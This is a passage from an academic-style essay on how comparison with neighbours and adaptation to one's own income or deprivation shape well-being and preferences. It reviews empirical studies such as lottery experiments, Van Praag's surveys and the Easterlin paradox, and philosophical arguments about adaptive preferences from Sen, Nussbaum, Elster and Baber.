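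It isn't clear, though, that the neighbours were trying to match the winners. Kuhn and colleagues note that winners may have passed on tips about cars and dealers, or given money to relatives who lived next door. Neighbours also can't have seen most of the BMWs for long, since only four of the 26 BMW winners surveyed still owned a BMW six months later.

Lottery wins can also push the winner's neighbours into bankruptcy. In *Does inequality cause financial distress?*, Agarwal, Mikhed and Scholnick (2016) studied Canadian lottery winners in neighbourhoods of 13 households on average. They compared bigger prizes with smaller ones, so every neighbourhood had a winner and chance decided how much the winner got. Each extra C$1,000 in the prize raised the number of bankruptcies among the winner's close neighbours by 2.4%, for example from 100 to about 102.

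The bankruptcy filings list what people owned. Agarwal and colleagues report that bankrupt neighbours had more valuable houses, cars and motorcycles where the prize had been larger, but no more in cash or pensions. That looks like competition over visible goods, and tips about car dealers don't explain it well. However, the filings don't show how neighbours who avoided bankruptcy spent their money. *Peers' Income and Financial Distress* (Agarwal, Mikhed and Scholnick, 2020), the published version, confirms that larger prizes led to more borrowing and bankruptcies. It also reports that the people who went bankrupt had taken on more secured debt, which is backed by an asset such as a house, but no more unsecured debt.

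### Buying more without feeling worse

The Dutch survey also asked people to rate their happiness from 1 to 10. The estimated effect of living in a winning postcode without winning was −0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.205 to +0.102. The 2008 version concludes that neighbours' winnings do not reduce happiness. This result may be compatible with Luttmer's, though the two seem to conflict.

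A winning postcode received about €218,000 on average. Shared among 19 households, this comes to about €11,500 each, or roughly half a year's income. According to Luttmer's simplest estimate, if neighbours' income rose by half, happiness would fall by 0.08 on his seven-point scale, or about 0.12 on a ten-point scale. The Dutch interval includes a fall of that size. This is only a rough calculation, since Luttmer's localities were thousands of times larger and lottery money arrives only once, but it suggests that the Dutch result rules out a large effect on happiness but not one the size of Luttmer's.

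The winners weren't detectably happier either, even though the prize was worth about eight months' income, so we should not expect a large effect on their neighbours' happiness. People with higher ordinary incomes did report being happier, so happiness may depend more on lasting differences in income than on windfalls. Kuhn and colleagues also consider whether six months was too long to wait, because the effects had already faded, or too short.

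Still, suppose the result is right, and neighbours' wins make people buy cars without making them less happy. A woman has a seven-year-old car and €8,000 in savings. In January she would rather keep the savings than replace the car. The family next door wins in February, and by June she would rather have a newer car, so she buys one. She rates her happiness at 7 throughout.

Her happiness ratings are the same in January and June, so a hedonist who trusts them would conclude that comparison had not affected her. Buying the car was a good choice by her June ranking but a bad trade by her January ranking, and the happiness ratings do not help us choose between the two. Someone who looked only at her purchases would conclude that she had got what she wanted.

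Other explanations are less troubling. She may have learned from her neighbours that newer cars are more reliable, and bought one because she had always wanted a reliable car. Or the neighbours' win may have bothered her in March, but stopped bothering her once she had the new car, before the survey arrived. In that case, she spent €8,000 to become as happy as she was before the win. We can't distinguish between these explanations using a survey taken six months later.

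### Imaginary choices

Asking people directly which situation they would prefer avoids some of these problems. Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds. In one, they would earn $50,000 and others $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000. Prices were the same in both. About half chose the first world, giving up half their income to earn more than others.

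In Model 1, someone chooses the poorer world if b is more than a third of a, meaning that a given percentage rise in others' income hurts her more than a third as much as the same rise in her own would please her. If we take the answers literally, about half of the respondents cared at least that much about relative income. In Luttmer's simplest estimates, b equals a, which implies that a typical person would easily prefer the poorer world.

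Solnick and Hemenway also offered people a choice between two weeks of holiday when others have one and four weeks when others have eight. The proportions are the same as in the income question, so anyone who weighed income and holidays the same way would answer both questions alike. Far fewer people chose the shorter holiday than chose the lower income. This is better evidence that people compare income more strongly than leisure than Frank's pair of questions provides. A later survey in France with the same kind of question had mostly similar results.

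The obvious weakness is that the choices were hypothetical. People may misjudge how much they would mind having less than others, or be embarrassed to admit that they would mind. They may also find it hard to accept that prices are the same in both worlds. In practice, somebody who earns $100,000 while everyone else earns $200,000 would be outbid for houses, so a respondent thinking of this could choose the poorer world without caring about rank for its own sake.

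### Who do people compare themselves with?

All the evidence on neighbours rests on the assumption that they are the right people to study. To examine this assumption, Kudrna (2023), in *Reference Groups and Relative Effects on Well-Being*, used data on more than 30,000 British and American adults to build over 300 measures of the income, wealth, education and employment of possible reference groups. She related these to eight measures of well-being in nearly 800 statistical models. Borrowing a method from genetics, she ranked the results by p-value, the probability of getting a result at least that strong if there were no relationship.

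Living among better-off neighbours was not consistently related to well-being. The relationship was more consistent when the reference group was people of a similar age in the same area, or when people reported where they thought they stood in "society". A person's wealth rank also predicted well-being well. Averages for whole American states or British local authorities, which took no account of who lived there, predicted it poorly.

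With 800 models, about 40 would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so the patterns matter more than any single result. Ranking by p-value also favours relationships that are easy to measure precisely, not necessarily the largest ones. The British data come from a study of ageing, so they provide little evidence about young people. Even so, the results are evidence against treating everybody in an area as one reference group.

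They are easier to reconcile with Luttmer's than they first appear. He divided neighbours by education and found that graduates were less happy where other graduates earned more (a coefficient of −0.40), while the earnings of non-graduates made little difference (−0.07). For non-graduates, the figures were −0.28 for other non-graduates' earnings and 0.02 for graduates'. He warns that these estimates are imprecise, but together with his finding about socialising, they suggest that people compare themselves with neighbours they know or resemble.

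People may not mention neighbours when researchers ask them directly whom they compare themselves with. Kudrna describes a survey by Clark and Senik of about 19,000 Europeans in paid work. Most said either that they compared their incomes with their colleagues' or that they did not compare incomes. Kudrna prefers not to rely on such answers, because people may compare themselves with others without noticing.

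Some studies find that people with richer neighbours report higher well-being. Kudrna lists several, including one by Ifcher and colleagues (2018), and notes that positive results are especially common for small areas such as American zip codes. This may be because rich neighbours pay for better parks and schools, and because their success gives people hope for their own future. People who benefit in these ways may still envy their neighbours. If good schools add 0.10 to someone's happiness and comparison takes away 0.08, a researcher will find only the small positive net effect.

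Kudrna also discusses a study by Deaton and Stone, which found that in most comparisons between American regions, people were better off where average income was higher. Deaton and Stone argued that this counts against the view that other people's gains cancel out one's own. Kudrna objects that they did not appear to take account of each person's own income. In Model 1, both points are partly right. Across regions, people's own incomes and their neighbours' incomes rise together, so the comparison estimates a − b, the gain when everybody gets richer. Deaton and Stone wanted to know this gain, but a positive estimate does not mean that b is zero.

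The estimated effect of comparison also depends on the statistical method. Kudrna reports that Brown and colleagues (2015), using British data, found that people were less satisfied when others with similar characteristics earned more. The effect disappeared when the analysis followed the same individuals over time. For reference groups based on geography, it became positive.

A study that uses the wrong reference group can miss a real effect of comparison. But researchers could use this to explain away every failure to find an effect, and with enough possible groups, one will always seem to matter. They can avoid this problem by specifying the group in advance, or by studying an event that changes what people see, so that they don't have to guess whom people compare themselves with. The Norwegian websites were such an event, since users could look up whomever they liked. This is a large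 part of why the Norwegian result is more convincing than any of the correlations with local income.

### Which of the four changes each study can detect

The householder's fall from 8 to 6 had four possible explanations, and the studies differ in which of them they leave open.

| Study | New want | Higher aspiration level | Frustrated positional preference | Different use of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
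| Luttmer, happiness | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely to explain everything |
| Perez-Truglia, happiness | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Kuhn and colleagues, cars | Possible | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| Solnick and Hemenway, choices | Not tested | Not tested | Detectable | Ruled out |

A change in how people use a questionnaire's scale cannot explain the Dutch car purchases, because a purchase is not a questionnaire answer. Any of the other three explanations could be right, since the buyer may have come to want a newer car, she may have stopped finding her old one good enough, or she may always have wanted to keep up. Telling a new want from a positional one is especially hard, for the same reason that the worker in Model 2 fits both descriptions.

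Imaginary choices work better here because the respondent considers both worlds at once. Her answer can reveal a positional preference she already has, but not what she would come to want after living next to the palace for a year.

In Norway, people may have changed how they used the rating scale. Someone who has just seen a millionaire's tax return may rate her own life lower without feeling any worse. The small change in how adequate people found their incomes is weak evidence that more than their use of the scale changed.

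Better surveys could separate these explanations. Luttmer mentions one technique, in which respondents also rate the lives of invented people. If the householder rates the same invented person's life an 8 before the palace is built and a 6 afterwards, her use of the scale has changed. A researcher could also ask her, before and after a neighbour's win, what income she would regard as enough and whether she would work longer hours for a bigger house. Her answers would show much more than her happiness or purchases alone.

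## How wants adjust to a person's own circumstances

In a Belgian survey that he published in 1971, the Dutch economist Bernard van Praag began asking householders what income they regarded as enough. He and his colleagues at Leiden later asked such questions in other countries. The answers depended heavily on what people already had.

*The Connexion between Old and New Approaches to Financial Satisfaction* (Van Praag, 2004) describes a method in which each respondent writes down the household income that she would call very low, low, still insufficient, just sufficient, good and very good in her own circumstances. This reverses the ordinary satisfaction survey, in which people rate their actual income.

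### Preference drift

Van Praag averages the logarithms of a respondent's six answers to get a single measure of her standard. Across households, this standard is about 0.5% to 0.6% higher for every 1% of extra income. He calls this preference drift, although people's aspiration level drifts rather than their ranking of incomes. A drift of 0 would mean that rich and poor people judge incomes alike. If the drift were 1, standards would rise in full proportion to income, and a raise would have no lasting effect on satisfaction. The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell, who discovered the effect independently, called it the hedonic treadmill and leaned towards a drift of 1. Van Praag could not confirm this in his data.

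Suppose a woman earns $40,000, considers $36,000 enough, and gets a 25% raise. With a drift of 0.6, the amount she considers enough eventually rises by about 14%.

| | Her income | What she calls sufficient | Income divided by standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the raise | $40,000 | $36,000 | 1.11 |
| Just after the raise | $50,000 | $36,000 | 1.39 |
| After her standard has risen | $50,000 | $41,200 | 1.21 |

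In the end, $50,000 satisfies her about as much as $43,700 would have by her old standard. Model 3 measures satisfaction in logarithms, and on that scale her rising standard has cancelled 60% of the raise's effect.

Most of this adjustment seems to happen within a few years. Kapteyn, van de Geer and van de Stadt (1985), in *The Impact of Changes in Income and Family Composition on Subjective Measures*, interviewed the main earners of 616 Dutch households in 1980, 1981 and 1982. They estimate that incomes in the current year have a weight of 64% in people's standards, incomes in the year before 23%, and incomes in the year before that 8%. They also estimate that a household's own incomes have a weight of 67% and those of its reference group 33%. But they assumed that these two weights add up to 100%, so their estimates can't show whether drift is complete. They also found that people of similar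 age, education and employment status were a poor stand-in for the reference group.

### Do higher standards make people less satisfied?

*The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness* (Stutzer 2003) compares people's income standards with their satisfaction with life, which Van Praag's colleagues had not done. It uses interviews with 4,462 Swiss residents between 1992 and 1994, who named the monthly household income they considered sufficient and rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. On average, they considered 4,422 francs sufficient and had 5,653. Presumably, then, many people who have enough by their own account still want more.

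Stutzer did not assume that the weights add up to 1. Among otherwise similar households, a 10% higher income was associated with a sufficient income about 4% higher, and a 10% higher average income in the community was associated with a sufficient income 1.9% higher. In the notation of Model 3, A is proportional to y^0.40 × Y^0.19.

Higher prices in rich communities may not fully explain the figure of 1.9%, because it was 2.3% for people who had contact with their neighbours and 1.2% for those who did not, although both groups pay local prices. The difference is marginally significant, and it is clearer when Stutzer measures local wealth by the share of rich taxpayers instead of average income.

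People with higher standards were also less satisfied than others with the same income. A doubling of the income people considered sufficient was associated with a fall of 0.27 points in life satisfaction. A doubling of actual income was associated with a rise of 0.19 points, or 0.30 points among people with the same standard. Once Stutzer accounted for the gap between income and standard, the level of income made no detectable difference, as Model 3 predicts.

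There could be other explanations, though. Unhappy people may name higher incomes because they hope money would help, and neurotic people may be both harder to satisfy and less happy. When Stutzer left out the 137 least satisfied people, the link weakened but remained significant. He also tried predicting people's standards from the incomes in their communities, which an individual's temperament does not affect, but in his full model the estimates were too imprecise to be of much use. The method also assumes Model 3, in which neighbours' incomes affect satisfaction only by raising standards, whereas in Model 1 other people's incomes lower satisfaction directly.

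Past income could raise someone's standard because she gets used to it, or because she comes to expect it. In *Money, Happiness, and Aspirations*, McBride (2009) tried to separate these influences in a laboratory. Students chose heads or tails for five coins in each round and won every coin that matched the computer's choice. They knew in advance how likely the computer was to pick heads. A sensible player could expect to win four coins if the computer picked heads 80% of the time, but only two or three if it picked heads half the time. After each round the students rated their satisfaction with the result.

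In McBride's experiment, students who won a given number of coins were less satisfied if they had expected more or if others had won more. When they had information about players who had faced the same odds, they compared themselves with those players. Their own earlier winnings hardly affected their satisfaction. McBride points out that a short experiment gives people little time to get used to anything, but he also suggests that past income may affect people mainly through what they expect. If so, a bonus that someone knows is a one-off should lift her standard less than a permanent raise of the same size.

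### The Easterlin paradox

If standards rise with income, a country could grow richer for decades without its people becoming more satisfied. The economist Richard Easterlin reported in 1974 that people with higher incomes are happier on average than others in their country, but that average happiness had not risen as countries grew richer. This pattern is called the Easterlin paradox. Clark and colleagues show that real income per head in the United States almost doubled between 1973 and 2004, while average happiness had essentially no trend. Among five European countries over the same period, life satisfaction trended upward only in Italy, the poorest, where it rose from 2.67 to 2.88 on a four-point scale.

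Easterlin's explanation was that aspirations rise with incomes. Knight and Gunatilaka (2009), in *Income, Aspirations and the Hedonic Treadmill in a Poor Society*, cite his finding that as Americans came to own more consumer durables, the number they wanted rose about as much. Clark and colleagues also point to comparison with others. Because one person's gain in status is someone else's loss, status can make rich people happier than poor people without making a country happier as its economy grows.

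As a rough guide, Stutzer's estimates imply that if everyone's income doubled, the income people call sufficient would rise by about 51% and life satisfaction by about 0.12 points on his ten-point scale. A rise that small would be easy to miss over thirty years. So on these figures, rising standards explain why growth adds little to satisfaction, but they don't cancel its effect entirely. The calculation treats differences between people as if they were changes over time, so it may well understate how much standards rise.

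Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers dispute that the paradox exists. In *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), they used data on more countries and found that people in richer countries were more satisfied. They found no income above which this link disappeared. The differences in satisfaction between rich and poor countries were similar to those between rich and poor people within a country. In Model 1, this suggests that a − b is about as large as a, so comparison with one's compatriots would have little effect. They also found that happiness tended to rise with economic growth.

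Easterlin and his colleagues replied in 2010 that this confuses the short run with the long run. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, but they found that over ten years or more, faster growth did not bring a larger rise in happiness. The difference in happiness between rich and poor countries does not settle whether income raises happiness, because rich countries also tend to have better governments and health care.

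Individual countries provide evidence for both sides, but it is hard to isolate the effect of income when a whole country gets richer. East Germans became considerably more satisfied between 1991 and 2002 as their incomes rose, but reunification also changed much else in their lives. In China, one survey that Knight and Gunatilaka cite found that average life satisfaction fell from 6.83 to 6.76 between 1995 and 2007, despite very fast economic growth. They think rising inequality and economic insecurity were partly responsible.

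### Do lottery winners get used to being rich?

Lotteries make this easier, because chance decides which players become richer. The prizes in the Dutch lottery were fairly small, but Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini studied larger ones in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020). They surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draws. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect lasted more than a decade with no sign of fading.

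This is strong evidence against complete adaptation, because with a drift of 1 the gain from the prize should have disappeared by then. Partial drift fits the result better, since most of the adjustment would have happened before the survey and the remaining gain would be stable.

The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller than the effect on life satisfaction. So the money might seem less beneficial to a hedonist than to a theorist who goes by people's own judgements of their lives.

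However, the Swedish result does not refute Easterlin. A lottery winner gets richer while the people around her do not, so she gains status as well as money. If everyone in Sweden had won, each person's standards would have risen with other people's incomes as well as their own. The winners' satisfaction is evidence about a in Model 1, but the dispute about economic growth is about a − b.

### Do standards fall as easily as they rise?

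If people get used to having more, they might also get used to having less. Kapteyn and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which someone names the lowest income on which he could make ends meet, and we take away everything above it. After a while he gets used to this and names a lower minimum, and we take away the difference again. Suppose that he and his reference group all start with $40,000. Based on their estimates, he would first name about $35,500, then $32,700, then $31,000. The process stops near $27,800, or 70% of what the others have, because the minimum he names also depends on their incomes, which have not fallen.

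This causes a problem for anyone who sets welfare benefits. If two families receive the same benefit, the family with richer acquaintances will remain less satisfied, even after both have got used to their new incomes. To make them equally satisfied, the state would have to pay that family more.

Standards seem to rise more readily than they fall, contrary to what the thought experiment assumes. In Stutzer's data, people who had once been much better off named a sufficient income about 14% higher than others with the same present income. People who had been much worse off named one only about 4% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that people's standards had mostly adjusted to a rise in income but not to a fall. Knight and Gunatilaka cite a similar result by Burchardt from ten years of British data. A fall in income left people less satisfied than others with the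 same income, but in the long run a rise made no difference.

Knight and Gunatilaka's own data are especially useful because they come from poor people. In their survey of roughly 9,500 households in rural China, respondents named the minimum income their household needed for a year. A household with half the income of another named a minimum about 13% lower. The difference grew to about 30% when Knight and Gunatilaka instead used incomes predicted from factors such as the education of the respondent's father, partly to deal with errors in reported income. That method works only if these factors affect people's standards solely through income, which is doubtful for a father's education. On either estimate, poorer households have lower standards, but their standards fall proportionally less than their incomes.

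Respondents who compared themselves mainly with people outside their village named a minimum about 10% higher. Households whose living standards had fallen in the past five years named a minimum 22% higher than households with the same income and no such fall. A family that has always been poor may have come to terms with a low income that a newly poor family still finds intolerable.

As in Switzerland, people with higher standards were less satisfied at a given income, though this effect was smaller than the effect of income. Knight and Gunatilaka conclude that the hedonic treadmill in rural China is only partial. They could not confirm that higher standards cause lower satisfaction, because their attempts to correct for other explanations gave imprecise results.

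The same survey bears on whether poor people really want less or only sound contented. Among the poorest third of households, 14% of respondents said they were unhappy or very unhappy with their lives, but 48% were dissatisfied with their incomes. Many evidently still minded being poor, although they did not say they were unhappy with their lives. A researcher who saw only the life ratings would overestimate how far their wants had adapted.

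But these questions are only about money, so they would not detect how the young woman who gave up medicine has adapted. She might no longer care about a career but still want a higher income as much as anyone. The answers also cannot show whether deprivation is any less bad because someone has adapted to it.

### Adapting to disability

Disability raises the same question, and here researchers have followed people since before they became disabled. In *Does happiness adapt?* (2008), Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee used British panel data to estimate that people who became disabled recovered about 30% to 50% of the well-being they had lost, depending on the severity of the disability. But Richard Lucas, using German and British panels in *Long-term disability is associated with lasting changes in subjective well-being* (2007), found substantial drops in life satisfaction and little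 recovery. Neither result supports the idea that people adapt completely.

Outsiders often expect disabled people to be less happy than they say they are. One reason may be that outsiders focus on the disability, while a disabled person also thinks about her friends, work and meals. If so, the outsiders' mistake could explain the difference without any change in what the disabled person wants.

Suppose a man rates his life an 8 before he loses the use of his legs, a 4 soon afterwards and a 6 five years later. He may have lost interest in hiking and taken up chess, he may want to walk as much as ever but have found other things to enjoy, or he may now use a 6 to mean "good, considering". To tell these apart, a researcher could ask him, soon after the injury and again five years later, what share of his income he would give up for a cure. If he says half both times, his wish to walk is as strong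 as it was, even though his satisfaction has partly recovered. Panel studies that record only well-being cannot distinguish him from a man who no longer cares about walking.

### Projection bias

People who know that they will get used to a change may still underestimate how much. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin call this projection bias in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). In their model, people foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but not the full extent. The utility someone expects is a weighted average:

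expected utility = (1 − p) × utility by her future tastes + p × utility by her present tastes

If p is 0 she predicts correctly, and if p is 1 she assumes that her tastes will never change.

Suppose the woman who earned $40,000 can get her 25% raise only by taking a job with longer hours. By her present standard, the raise adds 0.22 to her satisfaction, measured in logarithms as in Model 3. Once her standard has risen, the raise adds only 0.09. If p is 0.5, she expects a gain halfway between the two, or about 0.16. If the longer hours lower her satisfaction by 0.12, she takes the job and ends up slightly worse off than before.

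Van Praag's survey allows a similar comparison. A respondent's six answers show how she judges different incomes by her present standard, and he assumes that she makes decisions by that standard too. He then compares respondents with different incomes to find out how satisfied people are with the incomes they have. With a drift of 0.6, satisfaction rises with income only 40% as fast as her own answers suggest. If she does decide this way, she will expect a raise to bring two and a half times as much lasting benefit as it does. But Van Praag does not test this assumption. A respondent could fill in the survey by her present standard and still remember, when she gets a job offer, that the satisfaction from her last raise soon wore off.

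Knight and Gunatilaka offer some indirect evidence that people do not foresee the change. Villagers who expected their incomes to grow over the next five years were already more satisfied than those who did not, which the researchers take to suggest that these villagers did not expect their aspirations to rise too. However, rising aspirations only partly offset income gains in these villages, so even someone who predicted the rise perfectly could have expected to be more satisfied. Cheerful people may also be more optimistic about their incomes, which would produce the same pattern. A better test would be to ask people what income they will regard as sufficient in five years, and then ask them five years later what income they do regard as sufficient.

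The same bias would make people expect losses to hurt for longer than they do, which could be another reason why outsiders misjudge life with a disability. With both gains and losses, the mistake is in the forecast. Someone who knows that 60% of the benefit of a raise will wear off, and still wants the job with the longer hours, is not showing projection bias, whether or not her choice is wise.

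## The objection that satisfied wants may have been shaped by deprivation

If people who have little come to regard little as enough, anyone who measures well-being by preferences may overlook their poverty. Critics of preference-satisfaction theory turn this into an argument against it:

1. A person is well off to the extent that she gets what she prefers.
2. Deprivation can shrink a person's preferences until they fit what she has.
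3. So a deprived person whose preferences have shrunk in this way is well off.
4. But she is not well off.
5. So being well off is not the same as getting what one prefers.

Steps 1 and 2 lead to step 3, which contradicts step 4. Someone who wants to keep the theory must therefore deny that deprivation shrinks preferences, deny that the person is badly off, or revise the theory. The usual revision is to count only idealised preferences. But the simple theory may not need revision, because several of the standard examples support the argument less than they seem to.

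The best-known figures, cited by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, are from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. Begon (2015) reports in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* that only 2.5% of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", against 48.5% of widowers, although the widows suffered more from malnutrition and related illness. Sen explains that women had a subordinate place in the family and were used to poor health and little food. A government that relied on people's own reports would treat the widowers first.

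However, the widows were describing their health, not their preferences. A woman who has been tired all her life may call her health good because she thinks tiredness is normal, yet still want very much to be less tired. So the figures are strong evidence against distributing health care by self-report, but much weaker evidence that the widows wanted less.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives more detailed cases, also from India, in *Women and Human Development*. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She found the abuse painful and bad, but thought women had to put up with it, and it did not occur to her that he was violating her rights. She eventually left, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself,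 so she supported the children, and she did all the housework too. She did not see any of this as wrong or spend time wishing for anything else.

Nussbaum also talked to severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable clean water. They had not considered themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy, and had apparently felt no anger about them. After a government programme that set out to change how they saw their situation, they kept flies off their food, washed more often, and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. They were much more discontented, but they would not have chosen to go back.

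Nussbaum uses these cases against what she calls subjective welfarism, the view that all existing preferences count equally in politics and that society should decide by aggregating them. If Jayamma accepts her wages, Nussbaum argues, a subjective welfarist has to conclude that they should stay as they are. Subjective welfarism is a claim about political decisions, so someone could reject it and still believe that Jayamma is well off. Nussbaum finds that combination implausible, because she thinks the defects that make preferences a poor basis for political decisions also make them a poor measure of people's quality of life.

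### Elster on the Industrial Revolution

The women in Andhra Pradesh became more discontented as their lives improved. Elster asks whether something similar happened across Britain between 1750 and 1850. Historians debating whether the Industrial Revolution made people worse off compare wages, death rates, illness and employment. Elster points out that if the debate is about welfare, they also need to know what people wanted. He supposes that industrialisation raised people's wants faster than their ability to satisfy them, and asks what a utilitarian should say about it.

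His model has three possible societies. The numbers below, for total welfare, are invented, but they meet his conditions.

| | Pre-industrial society | Industrial society | More industrial society |
|---|---|---|---|
| By people's wants before industrialisation | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| By people's wants afterwards | 3 | 7 | 9 |

Before industrialisation, people live in the society they like best, and their welfare is 10. Afterwards their welfare is 7, and they long for a more industrial society. They are worse off than before, but they would hate to go back, because with their new wants their welfare in the old society would be only 3.

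A utilitarian who adds up welfare has to favour the pre-industrial society, because its total is 10 rather than 7. A utilitarian who thinks we can rank people's options but not add up their welfare has no answer, because the old society ranks higher by the old wants and the new society ranks higher by the new ones. In the preface to *Sour grapes*, Holton describes an extreme version of this second problem, in which people could adapt to anything. Whatever we did would then satisfy them, so their preferences could not guide us at all.

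Elster thinks the first utilitarian's answer is wrong. In his view, people who want more than they can get have stopped adjusting their wants to their circumstances, and this gain in autonomy can be worth some frustration. He rejects the idea that the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy.

Elster adds that people may have been frustrated because of unrealistic expectations rather than new wants. Suppose a farm worker moved to Manchester expecting to own a house within five years, and ten years later he is still renting. His wants may be the same as ever, and he may be unhappy only because he expected too much. A utilitarian could perhaps leave out frustration that comes from an irrational belief, but Elster doesn't think she could leave out frustration that comes from a new want.

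### The same argument about people with plenty

Elster accepts that the pursuit of material goods can go too far. He thinks that past a certain point it no longer frees people from adaptive preferences but enslaves them to "addictive preferences". He argues only that Britain had not reached this point in the early stages of industrialisation. The argument against preference-satisfaction theory can therefore also apply when preferences grow. In a rich society, comparison can enlarge a person's preferences until she is no longer satisfied with what she has. According to the theory she is then badly off, although she has plenty. Similarly, the widowers in Sen's figures complained far more than the widows but were better nourished.

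Economic growth may make such cases more common. *Scarcity* (Claassen, 2009) describes an argument by the economist Fred Hirsch about goods whose supply cannot grow with the economy. People want some of these goods as signs of distinction, while others, such as a quiet beach, become less useful as more people use them. As a country gets richer, more people can afford to compete for these goods, which make up a growing share of the economy. Hirsch thought this explained why growth brings frustration.

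The upward version seems especially troubling when someone has to distribute money. Suppose a villager earns $8,000 a year and regards that as enough, while a lawyer earns $150,000 and regards $300,000 as enough, because most of her colleagues earn about that much. Satisfaction in Model 3 depends on income relative to the aspiration level, so the villager's satisfaction is 0 and the lawyer's is −0.69. A government trying to make them equally satisfied would have to give money to the lawyer.

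A government that wanted to increase total satisfaction would instead favour the villager. If their standards stay the same, an extra $1,000 adds 0.118 to the villager's satisfaction and only 0.007 to the lawyer's, because it is a much larger share of the villager's income. The lawyer's high standard makes her less satisfied, but it doesn't increase how much she gains from extra money.

But this depends on how comparison works. In Model 2, a person's effective consumption is her own minus half of what others consume. Suppose everyone spends what they earn, the villager's neighbours also have $8,000, and the lawyer's colleagues have $296,000. The villager's effective consumption is $4,000 and the lawyer's is $2,000, so an extra $1,000 adds 0.22 for the villager and 0.41 for the lawyer. Even a utilitarian would give it to the lawyer. But the example has to be extreme, because if the lawyer's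 colleagues had $250,000, the extra money would add only 0.04 for her. So the upward version is mostly a problem for people who want to equalise satisfaction, and is much less often one for those who want to maximise it.

### Can one principle handle both directions?

The two cases are not exact opposites. It is hard to believe that Jayamma's life is going well, but fairly easy to believe that the lawyer is unhappy, and perhaps that her life really is going worse for her. But it seems absurd that other people should pay to put this right.

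Begon distinguishes two ways a preference can be unreliable. It may be a poor guide to what is good for someone, or to what justice entitles her to. The preferences of a hostage who has grown attached to her captor are unreliable in both ways. Begon thinks the fox's dislike of grapes is a poor guide to his well-being but raises no question of justice, since nobody owes him grapes. Some of Sen's widows may have preferences that are a good guide to their well-being but not to what they are owed. A mother who goes hungry so that her children can eat may be doing the best she can for herself, if she cares more about them than about her own health or will depend on them later, but she is still entitled to enough food.

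Begon doesn't discuss people like the lawyer, but the distinction applies well to them. The lawyer's frustration may be good evidence that she is badly off, but not of what she should receive. So where public money is concerned, the principle that what people are owed should not depend on how much they have learned to want can cover both those who have learned to want little and those who have learned to want a lot. Begon notes that someone who thinks people's interests directly determine what they are entitled to cannot make this distinction. The distinction also does not settle whether the lawyer or the villager is better off.

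Elster's test for adaptation works in only one direction. If the thing people want most is out of their reach, he takes that as proof that they have stopped adapting. The lawyer passes this test easily, however her wants came about. Elster does recognise that some upward changes are destructive, and borrows an example from the economist von Weizsäcker in which a person obsessed with novelty ruins himself by steps that each look like an improvement. Such a person might swap ten red scarves for nine blue ones, get tired of blue, swap those for eight red ones, and go on until he had none. Elster finds these cases easier than sour grapes, because curing the obsession makes the person both freer and happier. Curing Jayamma of her resignation without raising her wages might just make her miserable. But the lawyer's wish for $300,000 doesn't by itself show that she is obsessed.

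Another approach is to ask each person to compare both sets of circumstances. The villager would presumably rather have the lawyer's income, and the lawyer would not want the villager's. If both prefer the lawyer's circumstances, there is good reason to think the lawyer is better off, however satisfied either of them feels. This approach uses only preferences and treats the comparison the same way in both directions.

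It fails when the villager and the lawyer disagree. The villager may have come to prefer a simple life and have no use for the lawyer's money. Or the lawyer may care so much about rank that she would rather be the richest person in a poor village. About half of Solnick and Hemenway's respondents made a similar choice, taking a lower income that was higher than everybody else's. A preference theorist then has no obvious way to decide whose ranking to use.

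### Do deprived people really prefer less?

In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, the philosopher Harriet Baber (2017) argues that critics of preference-satisfaction theory have misunderstood what a preference is. She thinks poor people usually rank better conditions above their own, so poor women prefer those conditions even if they don't desire them. For example, a woman can rank equal pay above her present pay without ever longing for it.

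This seems right about Jayamma. Nothing in Nussbaum's description suggests that she would refuse the men's wages if the kiln's owner offered them with no strings attached. She had stopped hoping for more because she saw no prospect of getting it, which is different from being indifferent to money. If she would accept the higher wages, her employer is frustrating her preference, and the simple theory already implies that she would be better off if he paid her what he pays the men. Baber concludes that preference-satisfaction theory gives us a reason to dismantle the institutions that keep women from getting what they prefer. The philosopher Serene Khader, whom Baber quotes, objects that the theory would oblige us to fulfil "deformed preferences", but that worry doesn't arise if Jayamma's preference is for equal pay.

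Nussbaum emphasises that Jayamma saw nothing wrong in her treatment and that Vasanti had no idea her rights were at stake. But someone can want better treatment without holding the moral belief that she is owed it. A farmer doesn't think drought is unjust, but he would much rather have rain. Vasanti hated the abuse even when she thought it was part of a woman's lot. The women in Andhra Pradesh didn't know they were malnourished, but they probably minded being weak or ill.

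Baber's reply depends on whether we can find out what people would choose if they had better options. A review of Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* notes that revealed preferences can show only how someone ranks the options available to her. Jayamma stayed at the kiln, which shows that she preferred it to her alternatives, such as having no job. An economist who inferred from this that she was content with her wages would make the mistake Nussbaum criticises. So Nussbaum has a good case against relying on people's choices or complaints, even if she doesn't have one against the theory.

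Baber's reply also leaves the upward problem unsolved. The lawyer prefers $300,000 to what she has, just as Jayamma prefers equal pay, and their preference rankings alone don't show which of them is worse off. A preference theorist needs some way of comparing different people's preferences before concluding that Jayamma is.

Baber's reply also doesn't cover everyone, since a woman who believes that a wife should never earn as much as her husband might turn down a raise. Even if women who get better conditions never want to go back, that doesn't answer the objection, because their preferences may have changed along with their conditions. In Elster's example, people would refuse to return to the pre-industrial society even though they had once liked it best.

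### Wants that really have changed

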